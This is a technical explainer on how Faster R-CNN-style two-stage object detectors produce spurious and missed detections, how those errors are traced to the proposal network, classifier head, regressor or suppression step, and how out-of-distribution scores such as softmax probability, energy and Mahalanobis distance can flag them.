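# Detecting spurious and missed detections in two-stage object detectors with out-of-distribution signals

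## How a two-stage detector works and how its errors are counted

An object detector finds objects of chosen kinds in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. The standard example is Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues introduced in a 2015 paper of the same name. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls it a leading choice for high-accuracy work in driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

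A two-stage detector can report objects that are not there or miss objects that are present. A developer can count both errors on labelled test images. A car on the road has no labels, so any warning must come from numbers the detector already computes: its confidence, its first-stage scores and the network's internal features. Many methods turn these numbers into an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which estimates how much an image or region differs from the training data. The errors this score can reveal depend on what the detector computes and discards at each step.

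### One road image through Faster R-CNN

Suppose a detector is trained to detect four classes: car, person, bicycle and horse. A 1000 by 600 pixel image from a dashboard camera shows two cars (one half behind a hedge), a pedestrian, a bicycle against a fence, a deer on the verge and a mattress in the lane. Nobody labelled deer or mattresses in the training images.

The image first passes through the backbone, a convolutional network that usually starts from weights trained for image classification. The backbone outputs a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a vector of numbers describing the patch around it. In the setup of Ren and colleagues, neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart, so the road image becomes a grid of roughly 60 by 40. The design is fast because both stages share this map. Once the map is computed, generating proposals takes about 10 milliseconds per image,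 compared with about 1.5 seconds for Selective Search, the older method that grouped similar pixels.

At each grid cell the first stage, the region proposal network (RPN), starts from nine fixed reference boxes called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes about 20,000 anchors for the road image. For each one the RPN computes an objectness score, its estimate of the probability that the box holds an object, and four offsets that move and stretch the anchor. The horizontal offsets are

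$$t_x = (x - x_a)/w_a, \qquad t_w = \log(w/w_a),$$

where $x$ and $w$ are the centre and width of the predicted box, and $x_a$ and $w_a$ those of the anchor. An anchor 128 pixels wide with $t_x = 0.25$ and $t_w = -0.69$ moves 32 pixels to the right and shrinks to 64 pixels, which might suit the pedestrian. The vertical offsets work the same way.

Training uses intersection over union (IoU) to decide which anchors hold an object. IoU is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Sliding a box sideways by only a third of its width lowers its IoU with the original to 0.5. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with any labelled box is above 0.7, or if it fits a labelled box better than any other anchor does. Of the remaining anchors, those with an IoU below 0.3 with every labelled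 box are negative examples, and the rest are not used in training.

The name "objectness" is therefore a little misleading. Ren and colleagues define it in a footnote as membership in a set of object classes versus background, and the set contains only the labelled classes. If a training image contained an unlabelled deer, the anchors on it could be used as negative examples. The RPN may still give the deer on the verge a high score, because deer share shapes and textures with horses, but the training objective does not reward this.

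Neighbouring anchors produce near-copies of the same box. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting every box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeating this on the remaining boxes. With a limit of 0.7, about 2,000 boxes survive, and the original detector passes the 300 with the highest objectness to the second stage. Later versions pass more. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017), which extends the detector to also outline each object, used 1,000 proposals with a backbone that produces feature maps at several resolutions. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* also defaults to 1,000.

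Ren and colleagues tested how much the objectness ranking matters. The detector reached a mean average precision (mAP, the usual summary of detection accuracy) of 55.1% with the top 100 proposals and 44.6% with 100 proposals picked at random. The loss almost vanished with 1,000 random proposals, so the ranking matters mainly when the detector uses few proposals.

Proposals differ in size, but the second stage needs a fixed-length input. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), the detector that became this second stage, solved the problem with region pooling. It lays a grid, typically 7 by 7, over the part of the feature map under a proposal and keeps the largest value of each feature in each grid cell. This pooling rounds the box edges to whole positions on the feature map. *Mask R-CNN* (He et al., 2017) replaced the rounding with interpolation, so that the pooled features line up with the box. A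 few more layers then compress the result into one feature vector per proposal, which has 1,024 numbers in PyTorch.

From this vector the classifier head computes $K+1$ raw scores, called logits: one for each of the $K$ known classes and one for background, the label for every region without a known object. A softmax turns the logits $z_0, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

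which add up to 1. For the road image $K$ is 4, so each proposal gets five probabilities, and none of the five stands for an object of some other kind. The deer's whole probability has to go to car, person, bicycle, horse and background.

What counts as background depends on the training recipe. Girshick took a quarter of the training regions from proposals with an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled object. The other three quarters were background examples, taken from proposals whose highest IoU with any labelled object was between 0.1 and 0.5. His detection head therefore learned background largely from badly placed boxes around known objects. PyTorch's defaults put every proposal with an IoU below 0.5 in the background class, including those that overlap no labelled object.

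A layer next to the classifier refines the box. It computes four further offsets for each known class, so a proposal has one final box if it is a car and another if it is a person.

In the last steps, Detectron2, an open-source detection library from Facebook, discards the background probability and turns every class probability above a confidence threshold into a detection. A region can therefore become a detection even when background is its most probable class. For example, one with 0.60 for background and 0.35 for person becomes a "person" at any threshold below 0.35, and one of Detectron2's example configurations sets the threshold at only 0.05. A final round of NMS, usually with an overlap limit of 0.5, removes duplicates within each class. It does not compare boxes of different classes, as the documentation of PyTorch's *batched_nms* states, so the deer can end up with both a "horse"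 box and a "bicycle" box.

### Right boxes, wrong boxes and the threshold between them

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual scoring rules. A detection is a true positive if it has the right class, overlaps an object of that class with an IoU of at least 0.5, and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. Every other reported box is a false positive of the detector, or spurious detection. This includes a box around nothing, a box with the wrong label, a box that fits too loosely and a second box on the same object. A false negative of the detector, or missed object, is an object of a known class that no correct detection covers. One mistake can count as both errors. For example, if the only box on a pedestrian is labelled "bicycle", the detector has reported a spurious bicycle and missed a person.

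Suppose the detector produces five boxes for the road image. It puts "car" on the open car with a score of 0.95, "horse" on the deer with 0.70, "person" on the pedestrian with 0.55, "car" on a shadow with 0.35 and "bicycle" on the bicycle with 0.20. For the car behind the hedge it produces nothing. The image holds four objects of known classes, and the count depends on the threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Correct detections | Spurious detections | Missed objects |
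|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold adds the pedestrian and the bicycle, but also the deer and the shadow. No threshold can remove the false horse while keeping the pedestrian, because the false horse's box has the higher score, and no threshold can recover the hidden car.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of known objects that the detector finds. At a threshold of 0.50, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2. Plotting precision against recall over all thresholds gives a curve for each class. The area under that curve is the class's average precision, and the mean over classes is the mean average precision (mAP). The mAP measures performance over a whole dataset and does not identify which box in a particular image is wrong.

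Error rates are high enough to matter in practice. Miller and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on 4,952 images from COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the detector missed 28.8% of the 36,335 objects. A lower threshold would have reduced that share but produced more spurious boxes.

Some of the errors counted against a detector are errors in the labels. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) shows examples of unlabelled people in COCO, and of unlabelled people and bottles in PASCAL VOC, an older 20-class benchmark. A correct "person" box around one of these people counts as spurious. Missing labels in the training data also train the detector to treat some people as background.

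### Known and unknown objects

The hidden car, the deer and the mattress are three different situations that discussions of detector safety often treat as one. The car belongs to a known class but has no box, so it is a missed object. The deer is an unknown object, meaning that the detector was not trained to report its class, but the detector labels it "horse". Since there is no horse for the box to match, scoring counts a spurious detection. The mattress is also an unknown object, but the detector ignores it, so ordinary scoring counts no error. Miller and colleagues explain that if the target classes are person and dog, then trees, fences and frisbees are background, and the detector should not report them. By that rule, the detector is right to ignore the mattress, even though a driver would want a warning.

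A two-stage detector can label an unknown object as a known class or as background, and *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) names both outcomes. Older writing tends to leave out background. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes a network trained on a fixed list of classes as forced to pick a known label for an unknown object, often with high confidence, which is true of a plain image classifier but not of a two-stage detector. Which outcome occurs probably depends largely on how closely the object resembles a known class. In one example from *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), Faster R-CNN labels a goat "cow". The paper's examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

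Research on unknown objects uses separate measures for errors that mAP leaves out. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses absolute open-set error, which is the number of unknown objects that receive a known label, and wilderness impact, which compares precision on known classes with and without unknown objects in the test images. For ignored objects, it reports recall, the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector finds. It does not count wrong reports of unknown objects on PASCAL VOC and COCO because neither dataset labels every object in its images, so a box that matches no label may well contain a real object.

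All of this depends on the list of classes. If the list included "mattress", the same lack of a detection in the same image would count as a missed object.

### What a monitor does and how to grade it

A monitor is a procedure that reads the detector's signals while the detector runs and flags likely errors. It has no labels, so it cannot compute a box's IoU with the true box or check its class. It can only calculate a score from the image, the feature map, the objectness values, the proposals and the class probabilities, and flag a likely error when that score passes a threshold. To find spurious detections, it scores each reported box. A missed object has no reported box, so the monitor must first pick out a suspicious region or else assess the image as a whole.

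"False positive" now has two meanings. For the detector, it is a box with no matching object, like the "horse" on the deer. For the monitor, it is a flag on something the detector got right, like a warning about the pedestrian's correct box. The monitor's true positive is therefore the detector's false positive when it flags the false horse, and the detector's false negative when it flags a missed object. "False alarm" is ambiguous too, because Ren and colleagues use it for the detector's mistakes. It is clearer to use "spurious detection" for the detector's wrong box and "false alarm" for the monitor's wrong flag. Ordinary scoring also counts a flag on the ignored mattress as a false alarm, although that flag may be very useful.

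To evaluate a monitor, researchers run it on labelled images, sort the cases into errors and correct ones, and compare the scores of the two groups. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct cases flagged as the monitor's threshold is lowered. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

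Suppose two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct cases score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of an error and a correct case. The error at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct cases, and the error at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.3 and 0.1. The error therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC does not reflect how rare errors are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 detections are wrong and that a monitor flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It catches 16 errors and raises 98 false alarms. For missed objects, AUROC also depends on what the evaluator counts as a correct case. Including thousands of patches of empty sky, which are easy to score low, will raise AUROC without making the monitor better at finding a hidden car.

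FPR95 measures a monitor's errors at one limit rather than across the whole curve, and lower is better. Work on OOD detection usually sets the limit so that the monitor accepts 95% of the familiar or correct cases, then reports the share of unfamiliar or wrong cases it also accepts. Some evaluations instead set the limit to catch 95% of the errors and report the share of correct cases flagged.

This choice changes the FPR95. If 95% of the correct cases must pass, all three in the example above must pass, so the limit must lie above 0.5. The error at 0.4 then passes too, but the one at 0.9 does not, so the FPR95 is 50%. If 95% of the errors must be caught, both must be caught, so the limit must lie below 0.4. One of the three correct cases then triggers a false alarm, so the FPR95 is 33%.

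## Which part of the detector causes each error

The signals available to a monitor depend on which part of the detector caused the error. For example, the detector can miss the car behind the hedge in two ways, both of which leave the car without a box in the output. If the RPN never proposed the car, the classifier head computed no probabilities for it, so a monitor that reads those probabilities has no input for the car. If the RPN did propose the car but the head assigned the proposal to background, both stages have computed values for it.

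### Tracing a missed object to its cause

Miller and colleagues wrote a short algorithm that tells such cases apart on labelled images. For each missed object it takes the true box and class, the proposals, the same boxes after the regressor (the layer that refines boxes) has moved them, and every box's class scores. It uses two thresholds. A box covers the object if their IoU is at least 0.5, and a class counts as predicted if its score is at least 0.3. The checks start near the end of the detector and work backwards:

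1. Does any refined box cover the object? If none does, skip to step 4.
2. Does any of the covering boxes give the correct class at least 0.3? If so, the detector had a correct detection and lost it while removing duplicates. The cause is suppression.
3. Does any of the covering boxes give a different known class at least 0.3? If so, the cause is a wrong class. If not, the cause is background.
4. Did any proposal cover the object before the regressor moved it? If so, the cause is the regressor. If not, the cause is a missing proposal.

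Suppression is the least obvious of the five. Suppose one refined box covers the top 70% of the pedestrian and has a "person" score of 0.6, while another covers only the top 45% and has a score of 0.8. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so their IoU is 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. NMS with a limit of 0.5 keeps the smaller box because of its higher score and deletes the larger one, which fits the pedestrian better. The surviving box has an IoU of only 0.45 with the pedestrian, so it counts as a spurious detection and the pedestrian counts as missed. Miller and colleagues blame the classifier for this, because NMS works only if the best-placed boxes have the highest scores. This isn't always fair, because in a crowd NMS can delete a good box on one person for overlapping a correct box on the next, and the algorithm counts this as suppression too.

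The "background" category includes both a pedestrian whose best box has a "person" score of 0.28 and one whose best box has a score of 0.02. A slightly lower threshold would recover the first but not the second. A proposal can be missing either because none of the RPN's boxes fitted the object, or because one did but its objectness was too low to get it into the list passed to the second stage.

### How often each cause occurs

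Miller and colleagues ran the algorithm on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, a 50-layer backbone. Faster R-CNN missed 10,464 COCO objects, or 28.8%. They also tested RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that classifies every anchor directly instead of selecting proposals first. They ran both detectors on ExDark as well, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs.

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark |
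|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% |
| No proposal | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% |
| Suppression | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about Faster R-CNN's miss rate on COCO. The table that lists these shares gives 30.0%, or about 10,900 objects. A companion paper, *Why Object Detectors Fail* (Miller, Goode and colleagues, 2022), reports 10,463 missed objects for the same detector and dataset, so 28.8% is probably right. The shares may be slightly off for the same reason, but not by enough to change their order.

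For most of the objects that Faster R-CNN missed, the RPN proposed a well-placed box, but the classifier head gave no known class a high enough score. Miller and colleagues therefore suggested that high objectness without a detection could serve as a warning. A monitor that needs a proposal on the object could catch at most 80% of the COCO misses.

Comparing Faster R-CNN with RetinaNet, which has no proposal stage, shows how that stage contributes to missed detections. On a 640 by 480 image, RetinaNet classifies 163,206 anchor boxes, while Faster R-CNN passes 1,000 proposals to its second stage. Faster R-CNN misses about 5.8% of all COCO objects for lack of a proposal, against about 1.9% for RetinaNet. But RetinaNet misclassifies about 25% of objects as background, against about 17% for Faster R-CNN, and misses more objects overall (32.7%). Removing the proposal stage mostly shifts the errors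 to the classifier, which then has to reject far more background boxes.

A stronger backbone changed each cause's share of the misses very little. With ResNeXt-101, a deeper network, Faster R-CNN's miss rate in the same table fell from 30.0% to 27.6%, but background still caused 58.9% of the misses and missing proposals caused 20.1%.

### Why the causes differ between datasets

The images affect these errors more than the backbone does. Miller and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on 5,384 pictures from robots exploring tunnels and caves in a subterranean search contest, where the targets included backpacks, helmets and survivors. It missed 17.2% of the objects, and 82.8% of those misses occurred because it classified objects as background. On iCubWorld, where a humanoid robot watches a person turn a book, bottle or cup, the detector missed 37.5%. The leading cause there was assigning the wrong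 class, which accounted for about 56% of misses, 44.2 percentage points more than on COCO. Miller and colleagues infer that the training images lacked such viewpoints.

The team trained the detector for the subterranean images on about 28,000 of its own images, whereas the iCubWorld detector was trained on COCO, so training data may explain part of the gap between the two robot datasets. Still, a developer who measured the causes of errors on COCO would have expected the wrong mix of causes on either robot.

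In their companion paper, Miller and colleagues link the causes to object size. Objects without a proposal were mostly small, which helps explain why this cause is so common on COCO, where many objects are small. Objects missed because they got the wrong class were larger. Miller and colleagues guess that this is because large boxes often contain other things, as a table's box contains chairs and cups. If so, some of these "wrong" labels are not mistakes, since a "chair" box that covers the table may be a correct detection of a chair. The main cause also varied by class. Most missed benches had no proposal, while most missed sheep got the wrong class.

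All these figures date from 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated the count on later detectors. The closest work addresses different questions. *Enhancing Your Trained DETRs with Box Refinement* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied DETR and its descendants, transformer-based detectors that predict a fixed set of boxes and need no NMS. It matched predictions to labelled objects, then replaced either the boxes or the classes with the true ones. Perfect boxes raised average precision by about 25 points, and perfect classes by only 3.7 to 5.6 points.

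This result can be consistent with the finding that the regressor rarely causes a miss, because the two studies use different measures. COCO's average precision averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a box with an IoU of 0.6 is accurate enough for Miller and colleagues but still lowers the score in the later study.

Results from drone footage agree with the 2022 count. In *Memory Maps for Video Object Detection and Tracking on UAVs* (2023), recall was 97.4% and 98.8% before the step that removes duplicates and low-scored boxes, compared with 86.4% after it, so most of the missed objects had a box before that step. DETR may lose objects more gradually. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructs images from the features at successive stages, and an undetected bicycle and some potted plants fade from one stage to the next, though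 this evidence is a handful of images rather than a count.

### Types of spurious detection

A single failure is enough to make the detector miss an object, whereas a spurious detection occurs only if the RPN proposes the region, the head gives it a high class score and NMS keeps it. Spurious detections are therefore harder to attribute to a single part of the detector, and research has mostly sorted them by how they look in the output.

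The usual error categories come from *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox that compares a detector's reported boxes with the labels. It sorts errors by class and by the highest IoU with a labelled object, then measures how much mAP rises when only one type of error is corrected. The last column gives these gains for Mask R-CNN on COCO, where the uncorrected mAP is 61.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

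| TIDE category | Rule | Gain in mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | 3.3 |
| Localisation | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of the predicted class | 6.2 |
| Both | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of another class | 1.2 |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object that a higher-scored box has already matched | 0.2 |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every labelled object | 4.1 |
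| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error accounts for | 7.0 |

The separate gains add up to 22.0 points, less than the missing 38.3, because correcting several error types together gains more than the sum of correcting each alone. The gains also depend on the IoU threshold. At 0.9, correcting localisation adds 55.1 points.

The background category combines three kinds of detection that differ for a monitor. The first is a true mistake about background, like the "car" on a shadow. The second is a detection on an unknown object such as the deer, which TIDE gives no separate category. The third is a correct box on an object that nobody labelled. A monitor is right not to flag this box, but the benchmark counts that as a missed error. Bolya and colleagues inspected the 100 most confident background errors of Mask R-CNN on COCO and attributed 50 to bad annotations.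 They also found almost no background error on two densely labelled datasets.

*From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) reports that background errors stay high in newer detectors while the other TIDE error types decline.

Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Classification Refinement*, looked at the spurious detections that do the most damage, those with a score above 0.3. They ran Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and described three kinds:

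- **Part of an object.** The class is right but the box is too small. In one example the detector put a box on a cat's head with a score of 0.98. The head of a cat is enough to identify a cat, so the classifier has little reason to score the box low.
- **A similar class.** The box fits but the label belongs to a class with similar features. The detector called one cow a "dog" with a score of 0.96.
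- **Background.** The region resembles a known class or lies close to a real object. Each feature in a deep backbone draws on an area more than 1,000 pixels wide, so a patch of water beside a boat can have boat-like features.

Correcting every spurious detection would have raised mAP from 79.8% to 86.8%, and the few high-confidence ones accounted for 3.0 of those 7 points.

Cheng and colleagues attribute all three kinds of error mainly to the classifier head and the features it shares with the regressor. The same features have to serve a classifier, whose answer should stay the same when an object shifts within its box, and a regressor, whose output has to change. To test this, they added a second classifier that worked on image crops and shared no features with the detector, and trained it on the detector's confident mistakes. Multiplying the two classifiers' scores raised mAP to 82.3%.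 A deeper backbone with roughly as many extra parameters reached only 80.3%, so the gain did not come from size alone. In a later design, mAP fell from 83.0% to 78.4% as the second classifier shared more of the detector's layers.

This is good evidence that a separate classifier can catch errors that the head lets through, but weaker evidence about why the head fails, since the second classifier also had different training examples. The second classifier also had weaknesses. The conference version of the study, *Revisiting RCNN* (Cheng, Wei and colleagues, 2018), replaced the head's scores with those of a separate crop classifier, and mAP fell from 79.8% to 44.7%. That classifier gave an object's label to many boxes that held only a small piece of the object.

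The first stage contributes to false positives. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025), on pedestrian detection, argues that the proposal stage passes on more background regions than the second stage can reject. It adds that some proposals containing a pedestrian's torso are labeled as negative examples during training, which weakens the classifier.

Duplicates arise more simply, when two boxes on the same object overlap too little for NMS to remove one. If one box covers the left 60% of a car and another covers the right 60%, each has an IoU of 0.6 with the car but only 0.2 with the other box. NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.5 therefore keeps both, and scoring counts one as spurious.

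### Why the output does not identify the failing part

TIDE needs only the detector's output file, so it is easy to apply to any detector, but different failures can produce the same error category. TIDE classifies the earlier box on the upper 45% of the pedestrian as a localisation error. The regressor may have spoiled a good proposal, NMS may have deleted a better box, as in the example above, or the head may have given the better box a "person" score of 0.2. The output is identical in all three cases.

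Miller and colleagues sorted Faster R-CNN's missed COCO objects by TIDE's rules and by the internal algorithm. Under TIDE's rules, 41.6% of the misses involved a localisation error, alone or together with a wrong class. Another 47.2% fell into TIDE's "missed" category, which combines objects that had no proposal with objects that the head assigned to background. The internal algorithm attributed only 2.5% of the misses to the regressor and traced most of the localisation errors to the classifier. More than half of the missed objects had a faulty box on or near them, so a monitor that flags faulty boxes will sometimes also point to a missed object.

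Internal features can help find such boxes, but they help more with some error types than others. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained an estimator to predict the TIDE type of each reported box without labels, mainly for YOLOv8n, a small one-stage detector. They compared a version that used scores and box geometry with one that also used internal features, under 16 combinations of dataset, random seeds and amount of training data. Adding the features made background, duplicate and localisation errors easier to identify in all 16 combinations, but classification errors in only 2. One possible reason is that a cow classified as a dog also has dog-like features, so the features add little information beyond the score. The estimator works on reported boxes, so it cannot score an object that has no box.

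The table below shows where each error can leave a trace in a two-stage detector. The entries follow from the order of the computation, not from measurements. Many of the same traces also occur where the detector is right. The backbone has no column because its feature map covers the whole image, so it holds features at the location of every error, including objects that the RPN never proposed.

| Error | Trace in the RPN | Trace in the head and regressor | Trace in the output |
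|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, no proposal | At most a fitting box with low objectness | None from a box that covers the object | Sometimes a badly placed box |
| Missed, regressor | A proposal that covers the object | A large shift away from the proposal | Sometimes a badly placed box |
| Missed, wrong class | A proposal that covers the object, in most cases | A score of 0.3 or more for another class | Usually a box with the wrong label |
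| Missed, background | A proposal that covers the object, in most cases | At most a weak score for the correct class | Often nothing |
| Missed, suppression | A proposal that covers the object, in most cases | A score of 0.3 or more for the correct class | A higher-scored box of the same class nearby |
| Spurious, background | Possibly low objectness | Possibly a score split between a class and background | A box on its own |
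| Spurious, part of an object | Other proposals that cover more of the object | Often a high score for the correct class | Possibly a larger box around it |
| Spurious, similar class | Usually nothing unusual | Possibly a score split between two classes | Possibly two labels on one object |
| Spurious, duplicate | Several proposals on one object | High scores for the same class | Two overlapping boxes of the same class |
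| Spurious, unknown object | Possibly high objectness | Possibly a divided score or unusual features | A box with a known label |

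## Out-of-distribution scores at the classifier head and the problem of the background class

An OOD score at the classifier head is a single number computed from a proposal's feature vector, logits or class probabilities. The usual scores come from research on image classifiers, which make one prediction per image.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) describes how to transfer these scores to a detector. Each prediction that survives the confidence threshold and NMS has its own logits and, in most detectors, its own features, so the monitor can treat it like a small image. Two-stage detectors suit this method because region pooling gives every proposal its own feature vector. Montoya and colleagues could compute only output-based scores for YOLOv8, a one-stage detector, because it has no features that belong to a single predicted object.

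### Scores computed from the logits

Suppose a detector has only two object classes, car and person. For a blurred shape at the roadside, its head computes logits of 2.0 for car, 0.5 for person and 2.2 for background. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 9.03, which sum to 18.06. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.09 and 0.50.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability,

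$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k,$$

and a low value is suspicious. The roadside shape scores 0.50 if background counts as a class. If the maximum covers only the known classes, it scores 0.41, which is the detector's own confidence in a "car" box. If the monitor removes the background logit before computing the softmax, the car's probability rises to 0.82, because the shape looks much more like a car than a person. Two monitors that both use "maximum softmax probability" can therefore disagree about the same region.

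Entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. For three classes, that maximum is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). High entropy is suspicious, and the roadside shape has an entropy of 0.93 nats. Entropy can separate regions that have the same maximum probability. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give 0.69 nats, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04.

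ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", makes two changes to the maximum softmax probability. The first, as RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* sets out, is to divide every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With $T = 2$, the probabilities for the roadside shape become 0.39, 0.18 and 0.43. Temperature never changes which class comes first, but it can change which of two regions looks more suspicious. For a large $T$ and $n$ classes, the highest probability is approximately

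$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score then depends on the gap between the top logit and the average, whereas at $T = 1$ a single close competitor can pull it down. For example, logits of 5, 5 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.50 at $T = 1$, and logits of 1, 0 and 0 give 0.58. At $T = 1{,}000$ the order reverses, because the gaps are 1.67 and 0.67.

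ODIN's other change is to the image $x$. It moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the highest probability,

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(T)\right),$$

and then scores the changed image. The idea is that this raises the probability more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The step costs an image classifier one extra backward pass and one extra forward pass. It is more awkward in a detector, since each proposal has its own gradient and a changed image can also produce different proposals.

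The energy score skips the probabilities and uses the logits directly:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

A high energy suggests that a region is out-of-distribution. For the roadside shape, $E = -\ln 18.06 = -2.89$. Unlike softmax probabilities, energy changes when all the logits shift by the same amount. Adding 3 to each logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities, their maximum and their entropy stay the same, but the energy falls to -5.89. Energy can therefore separate a region that weakly resembles several classes from one that strongly resembles them all, even when both have the same probabilities.

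The extra information in the energy score may not be reliable. The usual classification loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all of a region's logits doesn't change it, and the loss doesn't directly force familiar regions to have low energy. In detectors, the advantage of energy seems small. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compared the scores on the same Faster R-CNN detections, and energy was at most about two AUROC points better than maximum softmax probability at separating unknown objects from known ones.

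### Scores computed from the features

Logits keep only one number per class. Distance scores use the longer feature vector $f$ and compare it with the vectors of training examples.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $f$ lies from the average of a class, relative to how much the training examples vary in that direction. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

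$$M(f) = \min_c \,(f - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_c).$$

A high value is suspicious. With a single feature, the square root of this expression is the number of standard deviations between $f$ and the average. If two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a distance of 2 units from the average is 1 standard deviation along the first feature and 4 along the second.

The classes usually share one covariance matrix, estimated from the differences between each of the $N$ training examples and the average of its own class:

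$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - \mu_{c_i})(f_i - \mu_{c_i})^\top.$$

For vectors of 1,024 numbers, this matrix has about a million entries. The training data vary so little in some directions that small estimation errors can greatly change the inverse. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix, which adds some variance in every direction. They compute the mixing weight from the training detections, so they need no unknown objects to set it.

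Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that a class forms one cloud around an average. The monitor stores the feature vectors of many training examples, usually scaled to length 1, and scores a new region by its distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$D_k(f) = \left\lVert \hat f - \hat f_{(k)} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $\hat f$ is the scaled vector and $\hat f_{(k)}$ its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour. A high value is suspicious. Choosing $k$ above 1 stops a single odd training example from making everything near it look familiar. The drawback is memory. Storing 50,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers takes about 200 megabytes at four bytes per number, compared with about 4 megabytes for a covariance matrix of the same dimension.

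Distance scores also depend on which layer supplies the features. Montoya and colleagues use the last layer before the logits, as is common for image classifiers. Lee and colleagues instead pool the output of the last backbone stage inside the proposal. Their Mahalanobis distance separated unknown objects from known ones far better on these features than on those from the head's layers. They argue that training layers only for the known classes does nothing to preserve what distinguishes unknown objects. The head may still retain some of this information. If only a few of its 1,024 features distinguish the object, a distance over all of them will mostly measure the others, whereas a trained classifier could pick out those few.

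### Why the background class breaks the question

An OOD input is easy to define for an image classifier. If the network learned handwritten digits, any image without one is OOD. A detector also trains on background, and Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* that the known classes and background together include all possible objects. This means that no object is OOD by the classifier's definition.

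The mattress in the lane shows why this matters in practice. Its correct label is background, and the training images may have contained unlabelled mattresses, which would make this one an ordinary member of the background class. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* relies on the presence of such unlabelled objects in the training images, using them as examples of unknown objects. A score that marked the mattress as familiar would not help the driver, even if it correctly reflected the training data.

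Background also varies far more than any known class. It includes sky, asphalt, fences, animals and loosely placed boxes around real cars. Suppose the head computes only one feature, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for cars, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5 for background. A region with a feature value of 4 would be a very unusual car, 4 standard deviations from the car mean, but it is only $|4 - 8|/5 = 0.8$ standard deviations from the background mean. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class, which here is background, so the region looks ordinary.

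Because of the same spread, a typical car, with a feature of 0, is only 1.6 standard deviations from the background average. If the head missed this car by assigning it to background, a monitor that looked for outliers among background regions would not flag it.

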